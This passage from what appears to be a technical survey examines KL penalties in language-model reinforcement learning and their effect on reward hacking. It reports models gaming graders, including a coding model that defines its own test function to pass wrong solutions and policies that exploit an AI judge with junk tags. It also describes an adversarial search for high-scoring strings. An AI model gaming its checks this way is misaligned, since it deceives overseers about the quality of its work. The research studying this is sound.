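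Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy stays within $K$ nats of the reference and learns from $M$ comparisons, they prove that

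$$\text{gain in quality} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The $K$ in the formula limits how selective the policy can be. The other term limits how much it can know, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and only a fraction $p$ of those bear on the prompt.

Suppose $p$ is 1%. With 600 comparisons, the data can support about 2.6 nats of drift and a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, it can support about 8.7 nats and a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and any further drift adds only risk. Five hundred times as much data therefore less than doubles the possible gain.

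To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, this form explained 99% of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, and there was statistical reason to prefer the square root only for the larger proxies.

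In these experiments, the researchers picked the response with the highest proxy score from up to 8,192 responses, or reweighted those responses to approximate the tilted distribution, without training a policy. Gao and colleagues compared picking the best of $n$ responses with PPO, and found that PPO used far more KL for the same change in gold score. A limit of 8.7 nats could therefore be much too strict for reinforcement learning. The comparison also shows a weakness of KL as a measure of optimisation. Changes that do not affect the reward can still add a lot of KL, and a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour greatly while adding little.

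### Rare outputs with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that some reward errors let a policy get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model and no improvement in quality.

Their argument depends on how quickly high scores become rare. Let $q_t$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$. The scores are heavy-tailed if $q_t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that

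$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{\lambda t}\, q_t = \infty \quad\text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

Now build a new policy from the reference. Pick a number $c$ and a much larger threshold $t$. Raise the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ from $q_t$ to $c/t$, and scale the other responses down evenly to make room. A share $c/t$ of the responses now scores more than $t$ each, so the average score rises by about $c$ or more. The cost is

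$$\text{KL} = \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{q_t} + \Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-q_t}.$$

As $t$ grows, the second term vanishes. The first is at most $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{q_t}$. With heavy tails, $\log(1/q_t)$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the first term vanishes too.

The table gives the cost of raising the average score by at least about 10, for one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed distribution:

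| Threshold $t$ | New chance of scoring above $t$ | KL if $q_t = 1/t^3$ (heavy) | KL if $q_t = e^{-t}$ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same gain $c$ in average reward with an ever smaller KL divergence by producing rarer and more extreme outputs. Since $c$ can be any number, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum, however large β is. The sum $Z$ in the formula for the tilted distribution is infinite, so there is no tilted distribution for training to approach.

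Meanwhile, the policy almost always answers as the reference policy would. If the true quality of responses has no heavy upper tail, a policy with a KL near zero is no better on average than the reference policy. It can be worse on average only if very bad responses have a heavy tail.

A language model with a maximum response length has a finite number of possible outputs, so its scores have a highest value and strictly can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues still treat scores as heavy-tailed in practice if they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well. Even one mistaken score can cause reward hacking despite a KL penalty. For example, we can add to the earlier answers A, B and C a string of gibberish that the reference policy writes once in a billion responses and the reward model mistakenly scores at 30. The optimal policy then writes the gibberish 99.99%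 of the time with β = 1, and 0.3% of the time with β = 2. An output with reference probability $p$ starts to dominate the optimal policy when its score exceeds the others by about $\beta\log(1/p)$, which is 20.7 here for β = 1. A bounded reward, such as the sigmoid of the centred score, prevents errors of that size.

### When errors are harmless

The same paper also has a reassuring result. Write the proxy reward as true quality $V$ plus an error $X$, and suppose that both are light-tailed and that they are independent across the reference policy's responses. The tilted distribution multiplies each response's probability by

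$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}.$$

Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$. Whenever the tilted distribution exists, average quality is the same as it would be if the reward model made no errors, although the KL divergence is higher because the policy also optimises for the errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

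Independence is a strong assumption, and the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores is evidence against it. If errors were independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of every gain in proxy score would be real and the gold score would never fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad, but they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

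Weaker assumptions may not be enough, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In one of the paper's examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. As the required proxy score rises, the responses that reach it are increasingly middling ones with large positive errors. Their average quality approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the better middling responses need slightly smaller errors to reach the score. The paper's conclusion still holds, since quality would have risen without limit if the proxy had no errors.

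### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

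A sample of 16,000 texts is unlikely to include outputs that occur once in a billion, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG), an automated method first developed to find strings that make chat models misbehave. The best string it found scored 2.2377, compared with 0.3329 for the Llama model's usual output. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70.

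Suppose a policy writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence and its gain in reward are

$$\text{KL} \approx 0.01\,(\log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35, \qquad 0.01\,(2.2377 - 0.3329) = 0.019.$$

The paper reports a gain of 0.02571, which is the sum of the two rewards rather than their difference, so the usual reward may really have been −0.3329. Either way, the gain is tiny. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could keep only the best 1.6 of every million Llama responses, which would average 4.9 standard deviations above the mean if rewards are normally distributed. Heavy tails would allow high reward at low KL divergence, but that is not possible here, or at least ACG did not find a way to do it.

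This evidence is limited because it covers only two reward models, both small by current standards, and one search method. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues worry more about future rewards based on real-world results. Trading profits, for instance, are heavy-tailed, and capping them would remove an agent's reason to avoid enormous losses.

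They also acknowledge that their extreme policies are only one family among many that score well, and that training may never find them. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. In those runs, improving answers and hacking the reward both use up the same limited KL. If a hack can become more severe without using more KL, they expect training to favour the hack. They argue this from a toy model and did not test it.

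### Charging more for rare outputs

KL divergence makes the heavy-tailed shortcut cheap because it charges only for the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. The chi-squared divergence charges for the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

If a policy gives 1% probability to a response that the reference produces once in a million samples, the KL is 0.08 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 100. The heavy-tailed policy in the first row of the table above has a KL of 0.15 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

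By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average of any reward by at most the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. If that standard deviation is finite, a chi-squared penalty therefore prevents the policy from gaining a large reward through a very small divergence. Some heavy-tailed reward distributions have an infinite standard deviation, so such gains may still be possible for them.

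Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the limit into a guarantee about the intended reward. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the intended reward on the reference policy's outputs, and they say that hacking has occurred if optimising it leaves the policy worse than the reference. Let $k$ be the correlation, and let $G$ be a policy's gain over the reference in standard deviations. Then

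$$G_{\text{intended}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-k^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the intended reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4 and the same proxy gain, the lower bound would be −0.375, which does not rule out hacking.

The guarantee is hard to use for long responses, because chi-squared divergence compounds from token to token. If each of 500 tokens independently contributes a divergence of 0.01, the total is about 144. At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 7 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement.

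In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a larger reward model stood in for the intended reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The supervised starting model had an intended reward of 16.37. Training on the proxy with no penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty gave 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty 16.94, each at its best penalty weight. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty, but the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Using either penalty made a much larger difference than the choice between them. The researchers did not train a policy on the larger reward model for comparison because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack that model too.

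Huang, Zhan and colleagues had also proposed a chi-squared penalty in 2024 for a method similar to DPO. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical.

What the penalty compares may matter more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot's whole response can count as one action, but an agent's actions change the situations it meets later. In a simulation of insulin treatment, policies whose doses stayed close to the reference policy's at each moment could still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising the KL between doses gave no improvement on the reference policy. Penalising divergence in the doses and the situations reached, taken together, cut the average loss by about a third.

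### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition of a proxy but do not settle for a lower bound. They consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and choose the policy whose worst result across all of them is best. The worst case has an exact formula, so training maximises

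$$k\,G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-k^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

The new term, $G_{\text{proxy}}^2$, subtracts the divergence needed to achieve the proxy gain, so the penalty applies only to the rest. In the example with a divergence of 1, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.375 to 0.46 standard deviations.

In an RLHF test, Liu and colleagues' method achieved a worst-case reward of −0.10, compared with −1.84 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Its intended reward was lower, at 16.32 compared with 16.51, from a starting point of 15.97. The real improvement was therefore about a third smaller, in exchange for protection against rewards that turned out not to be the true one. That may be worthwhile when a mistake would do serious harm. However, the new method directly optimises the worst-case score, so a better score is weak evidence that the method is safer in general. Liu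 and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the correlation when nobody knows the intended reward.

### A reference that only imitates people

Using any of these penalties assumes that the reference policy is safe to stay close to. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) questions this assumption. A pretrained language model predicts what people would write. If the penalty could be measured against people's actual behaviour, anything they never do would have an infinite KL. But limited training data can't rule such behaviour out, so the model has to give it some probability, especially in unfamiliar situations, and the KL is then finite.

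Suppose that in such a situation the predictor gives a 0.1% chance to some simple behaviour that all the humans it imitates would avoid. A policy that always behaves this way has a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, from the predictor. After the first few steps, the context shows that the behaviour has begun, so the predictor assigns a high probability to it continuing, and each further step adds little to the divergence. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the total is about 0.007 nats per token. A chi-squared penalty for the same behaviour would be 999, which discourages it much more strongly but relies on the same uncertain predictor.

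Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised Bayesian predictor, using algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple a behaviour is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Simple behaviours incur little KL penalty because such a predictor never gives them very low probability without evidence. The proof doesn't rely on heavy tails or errors in computing the KL, but it does require a policy capable enough to find and exploit the predictor's uncertainty. The researchers said in 2024 that existing systems were too weak to fail in exactly this way, though when they fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning, they found signs that the problem could matter in practice.

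### Penalty strength and hacking in code

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how a KL penalty affects reward hacking. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, using a grader with a known flaw. Each problem names a function, `run_tests()`, that will evaluate the solution. If the model defines that function itself and the function runs without an error, the grader gives full marks. The researchers counted a response as a hack if it earned full marks this way with a wrong solution.

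Training used a system prompt describing an expert Python programmer. The table gives results on held-out problems under that prompt and with no system prompt, as averages of three runs:

| Training | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, no system prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 45.4% | 43.3% | 49.8% | 41.8% |
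| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty only when there is no system prompt | 44.2% | 45.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

Without a penalty, the model hacked in about half of its responses, and in 53.6% even when the prompt told it not to. An ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, fifty times the value in DeepSeek-R1's first stage, eliminated the hacking. It also prevented most of the learning, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's under all four prompts tested. This resembles the early stopping described by Gao and colleagues, in that the penalty kept the policy close to where it started.

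The last row is Zhao and colleagues' own method. It generates some responses with no system prompt and penalises their KL divergence from the original model, but applies no penalty under the prompt used for training. Hacking nearly disappeared, and accuracy was about as high as with plain GRPO. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than that on hacking. A gain of 4 points is only six of the 150 test problems, and accuracy under plain GRPO had a standard deviation of up to 6.3 points between runs. Plain GRPO also produced no gain when there was no system prompt.

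The written objective does not explain why either penalty worked so well. A passing solution or a successful hack earned 3 points, so with β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a hack over an honest failure by $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. GRPO's normalisation changes this figure, but it remains enormous. Correct solutions get the same multiplier. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time and hacks it once in a million attempts, the optimal policy solves it honestly 10,000 times for every hack. On a problem that the model can't solve, the optimal policy almost always hacks. This model failed more than half of the test problems, yet the trained policy never hacked, so training must have stopped well short of the optimum.

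The same is true of Zhao and colleagues' method, whose objective contains no penalty for hacking under the training prompt. They suggest that the penalty made hacking rarer everywhere, so there were fewer hacks for reinforcement learning to reward. Their supervised experiments support this explanation. When they trained the same model on written examples of hacking, so that it didn't have to discover hacks itself, a similar penalty cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but the rate under the training prompt was 74.2%.

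Under ordinary prompts, hacking stayed at or below 0.7% for penalty weights from 0.01 to 1, though larger weights reduced accuracy. But when a prompt described the loophole and told the model to use it, the model hacked 7.6% of the time at a weight of 0.01. If the penalty works by keeping the model from discovering the exploit, hacking could still start under the same penalty in a longer run or with a model that is better at finding exploits.

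## What happens when the KL penalty is removed?

The KL penalty that stopped Qwen3-4B from hacking its grader also stopped it from learning much. To avoid this, many engineers now remove the penalty by setting β to zero, mostly in training where a program checks the answers. This often does no harm and can raise accuracy if the checker is reliable, but it can ruin the policy if the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

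### Current practice

RLHF still usually includes the KL penalty, as Lambert notes, but recipes for verifiable rewards vary more. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model for coding and agent tasks, reports removing the penalty from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as models trained without the penalty, and a 2025 Kimi report as keeping it for stability. Lambert says that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty or reference policy, so the two accounts may refer to different Kimi models.

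Other developers keep a weak penalty or vary its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different strengths. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction following with a KL coefficient of β = 0.0001.

The usual argument for dropping the KL penalty, that a checker is harder to fool than a reward model, depends on the quality of the checker. For *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 14,601 command-line tasks for training agents, each with its own tests. A language model classified 76% of the tasks as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and another 11% as leaking the answer. The researchers had the tasks repaired, which fixed the reward itself in a way a KL penalty cannot, and trained with β = 0. Their 9-billion-parameter model scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench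 Lite, a set of command-line problems, compared with 59.8% when it trained on the unrepaired tasks.

Another argument for removing the KL penalty is that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. NVIDIA's researchers reply that this mostly applies to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their model had already learned to write coherent reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and they found that a small penalty helped keep training stable.

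The penalty also takes memory and time. Computing it requires the reference policy's probability for every sampled token, so the training system must store a second set of weights and run that model on every response. For a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, those weights take up 64 gigabytes.

### The same penalty under three kinds of reward

Ackermann and colleagues trained models with and without the penalty under three kinds of reward. They made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and they did not divide by the standard deviation. The first two rewards scored answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one with a rule-based check and the other with a small language model that was given the correct answer. The third was a reward model trained on preferences between chat responses. The table gives accuracy for the maths problems and, for chat, the share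 of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
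| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

With the rule-based check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the other two rewards, it helped every time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against the judge showed the largest effect. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty. Policies trained this way learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. All these models are small, and the 1.5-billion-parameter maths results come from single runs, but the pattern fits how practice differs between reward models and checkers.

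Ackermann and colleagues also tried penalising the squared size of the policy gradient, which steers training away from narrow peaks where a small change in the policy changes the reward a lot. They argue that mistakes in a reward often form such peaks. This method beat both the KL penalty and unpenalised training in all seven settings, reaching 67.8% in the one where unpenalised training had collapsed. They acknowledge that it would not help with a mistake that covers a broad region.

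### Stability over long runs

Training without a KL penalty can be unstable even with a perfect checker. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes training a Gemma model to write database queries. In a run with β = 0, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy soon levelled off. A second run used β = 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Its entropy fell more slowly, and its accuracy kept improving well past the point where the first run had stalled. Because β was zero by the end of both runs, the early penalty changed the course of training but not the final objective.

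The performance lost by keeping a KL penalty can outweigh the stability gained. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training small models for mathematics, raising β to 0.04 in long GRPO runs delayed their collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. Lambert, a co-author of *Tmax*, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe in that work but reduced the reward, so the final recipe left it out.

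The *Tmax* runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The researchers found other ways to prevent this, which were to compute the output layer in 32-bit precision, sample 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, and make the machines that ran the agents' commands more reliable. The last change alone could allow a run that had collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly for 1,000. Lambert adds that instability was absent when an agent took fewer than five turns and grew once it took more than 10. This fits the concern about drift from the sampling policy. A penalty towards the starting model limits that drift only indirectly, but it can still work, as shown by Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, which were unstable without a penalty.

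### Diversity and training accuracy

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies the trade-off in a setting simple enough to analyse. A one-layer transformer must find a path between two nodes in a 100-node network, and usually many paths are correct. The researchers first trained it on example paths, then used policy gradient to reward each valid path. They measured diversity as the number of different correct paths among 100 samples for the same pair of nodes.

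Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but its diversity fell until it gave only one path per pair. By then its accuracy on new pairs was falling too. With a penalty, the model kept many paths but never reached full training accuracy, and a larger β increased diversity and reduced accuracy.

Wang and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, diversity is expected to keep falling even after every answer is correct. Suppose two next steps are both valid and each has a probability of 50%. The model samples one and earns a reward, and training raises that step's probability to 60%. The other step was equally likely to be sampled, so each step's average probability is still 50%, but either update makes the policy less even. Nothing in the objective restores the balance, and the imbalance tends to grow.

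The proof assumes a reward of 1 for a correct path and no baseline. GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero when the whole group is correct, so this kind of drift would stop once the policy was always correct. By then, the policy may already have lost much of its diversity through the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe, towards more likely answers.

With a penalty, the probability $q(k)$ of moving to node $k$ settles at zero or in proportion to

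$$q_{\text{base}}(k)\, e^{v(k)/\beta},$$

where $q_{\text{base}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $v(k)$ is the chance that a path through $k$ turns out to be valid. This is the tilted distribution applied to a single step. Suppose β = 0.2, and a step either leads to a valid path for certain or never does. The penalised policy multiplies the odds of a good step by $e^5$, or 148. A capable base model that already takes good steps 90% of the time ends up making an error in fewer than one step in 1,000. A weak one that takes them 2% of the time still goes wrong on 25% of steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves diversity and helps generalisation when the base model is capable, but holds back a weak one. They suggest that this is why other studies of the penalty seem to contradict each other.

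Large language models are usually trained with much smaller KL weights, for which the formula predicts almost no loss of accuracy. With the weight of 0.04 used in *PrAg-PO*, the optimal policy would nearly always be right on any problem that the starting model could solve even once in a million attempts. The lower accuracy in those runs therefore probably came from slower progress towards the optimum, and the planning study is only an analogy for it.

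### Moving the reference policy

Some engineers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy, as DeepSeek-R1's developers did. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the effect on the objective is easy to derive. Starting from the original reference $\pi_0$, the first two rounds give

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}.$$

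Ackermann and colleagues note that the policy after $i$ rounds is the same as one trained once with penalty weight $\beta/i$. In the example with answers A, B and C, four rounds at β = 1 end at the optimum for β = 0.25. Each round moves the policy at most 0.31 nats from its current reference, but the policy ends 3.67 nats from where it started. With enough rounds, it would give only the highest-scoring answer. Therefore, neither a reported β nor a low KL to the latest reference limits the total drift from the starting policy.

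NVIDIA's researchers introduced resets of the reference model because they found that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and made updates smaller. They reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and restarted the optimiser at the same time. After the first reset, scores recovered and kept rising with the other settings unchanged. Several later stages also changed the data, the reward or the number of responses per prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the new reference contributed. Restarting the optimiser may have mattered more, because the KL penalty hardly needed weakening: with β = 0.0001 and a reward of 1, the optimum of the original objective already multiplied the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10{,}000}$.

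Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets simply had the same effect as lowering β. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched this. Resets did not help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which won 82.0% of comparisons with them and 82.5% without. On the chat task in the table above, resets were slightly better than an ordinary penalty for one model size and worse for two.

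Resets and a smaller β have the same optimum under the formula, so the researchers explain the gain by how training reaches a policy. After the reward levelled off in each round, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs, which gave the next round a safer starting point. Resets also take many more training steps, which may account for some of the gain.

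### Staying close without a penalty

Removing the KL penalty does not make a policy drift from its starting model without limit. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 in which the KL to the starting model rose and then fluctuated over about a million responses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point because it trains on the model's own answers. It can only reinforce answers the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would almost never produce.

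In one study, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on maths, science questions or tool use, with either GRPO without a KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning, across dozens of settings. The resulting models were then tested on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while the supervised models often lost a lot. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern.

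To find out why, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also learned from wrong answers. The two methods that used the model's own answers shifted the model less and caused less forgetting. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. Lambert describes similar findings in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which trained models on several tasks in sequence.

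The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and trained models on the new task, averaged over the starting model's answers. A curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment (the figure Lambert quotes), but 71% for the language models. The image experiment also included supervised training on correct labels chosen to change the model as little as possible. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that staying close to the starting model matters more than the choice of algorithm.

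Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions, a policy gradient converges to the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL from the starting model. If the model can represent it, this policy is the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out, which is also what training with a KL penalty approaches as β falls to zero. The proof treats each update as fitting the model to all of its correct answers at once, which preserves their proportions. Ordinary training takes small steps that can favour one correct answer, which may explain why the policy in the planning study collapsed to one path.

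A policy can lose most of its variety while staying close enough to the original model to keep its other abilities. Suppose a model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 30%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and is otherwise wrong. Filtering out the wrong answers gives a policy with a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the original model. Always giving the most common correct answer raises the divergence only slightly, to 1.20 nats, whereas supervised training on the rarest one would raise it to 6.9 nats.

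Shenfeld and colleagues did not compare GRPO with and without a penalty, so their results do not show that the penalty is redundant. They also say they do not know why a larger KL disrupts earlier abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. They did not test reinforcement learning on stale samples, a practice now common in training agents.

### Earlier abilities and readable reasoning

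Developers of large models still have to deal with forgetting. GLM-5 went through separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, and its developers say that such a sequence can gradually wear down earlier skills. They added a final stage in which checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers. For each token that the model writes, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

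*GLM-5* removes the KL penalty to speed up learning, then finishes with a stage that trains almost entirely on one. In that final stage, the training signal at each token, averaged over the model's own samples, is minus the KL divergence to a teacher model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* instead combines reasoning, agent and chat training in one stage to avoid forgetting.

A KL penalty does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities either. InstructGPT was trained with one and still got worse on public language benchmarks, so its developers mixed pretraining text into the updates. Conversely, the 9-billion-parameter *Tmax* model improved on related tasks after training on command-line tasks with no penalty (β = 0). Its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on fixing software bugs, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on competition maths with access to a terminal. Ivison and colleagues did not report tests of less closely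 related abilities, such as open-ended chat.

A checker that looks only at the final answer gives no reward for readable reasoning, so a KL penalty towards a fluent reference model could help keep the reasoning readable. These experiments did not measure that effect separately. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers rewarded the model for keeping to one language, and found that excluding very unlikely tokens during sampling also helped, provided that the update excluded the same tokens. In the third stage of *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's model began repeating its answers and failing to stop despite a small KL penalty, so the researchers also penalised responses that did not end properly.

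## How can the trained policy be checked against the written objective?

Several tests can detect, without human judgement, whether training has departed from its written objective. They compare the policy's probabilities, the code's gradients or whole training runs with what the objective predicts. A rising reward curve is not sufficient evidence that training has followed the objective, because a policy can get more reward than the objective's optimal policy by drifting too far from the reference.

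### The log-ratio test

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the quantity

$$s(y) = r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

has the same value, $\beta\log Z$, for every response to a prompt. To test a trained policy, an engineer collects several responses to one prompt, scores them, and computes the log-probability of each under the policy and the reference. On a plot of β times the log-ratio against the reward, the points should lie on a line of slope 1. Each prompt has its own line because $Z$ differs between prompts.

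Suppose that training with β = 1 on the earlier answers A, B and C ends with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01:

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Trained policy | Optimum | β × log-ratio (trained) | $s$ (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.739 | −0.41 | 0.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.201 | 1.47 | −0.47 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.061 | 0 | 2.00 |

At the optimum, $s$ would be 0.20 for all three answers. Its value for C is far higher, so the policy gives C too little probability, by a factor of $e^{1.80}$, or about 6. The policy also gives B nearly twice its optimal probability and A slightly too little.

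The problem would not show up in ordinary training curves. The policy's expected reward is 0.41, higher than the optimum's 0.32, and its entropy is 0.72 nats, the same as the optimum's. But its KL from the reference is 0.33 nats, compared with the optimum's 0.12, so it scores only 0.08 on the objective, compared with the optimum's 0.20.

The shortfall has a simple formula. Any policy's objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the KL term is zero at the optimum, so

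$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

In the example, both sides equal 0.116.

### Reading the plot

How the points deviate from the line can suggest a cause. If they lie on a straight line of slope 0.5, the policy is the optimum for a penalty weight of 2β, possibly because training stopped early or the code rescaled the reward.

A curved plot, rather than a straight line, suggests that the penalty applied in training differs from the one in the written objective. For example, with K3 in the loss, a policy choosing among A, B and C would settle at the forward-KL optimum. At β = 1, the log-ratio would then rise by 0.68 from A to B and by 3.86 from B to C, instead of by 1 each time.

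GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the slope. With right-or-wrong rewards, large groups and a correct KL penalty, its optimum has a slope of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the trained policy's success rate on the prompt. The slope is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 95%. A GRPO run can therefore fail the test even if the code works as its developers intended, because the code maximises the arcsine objective instead of the success rate.

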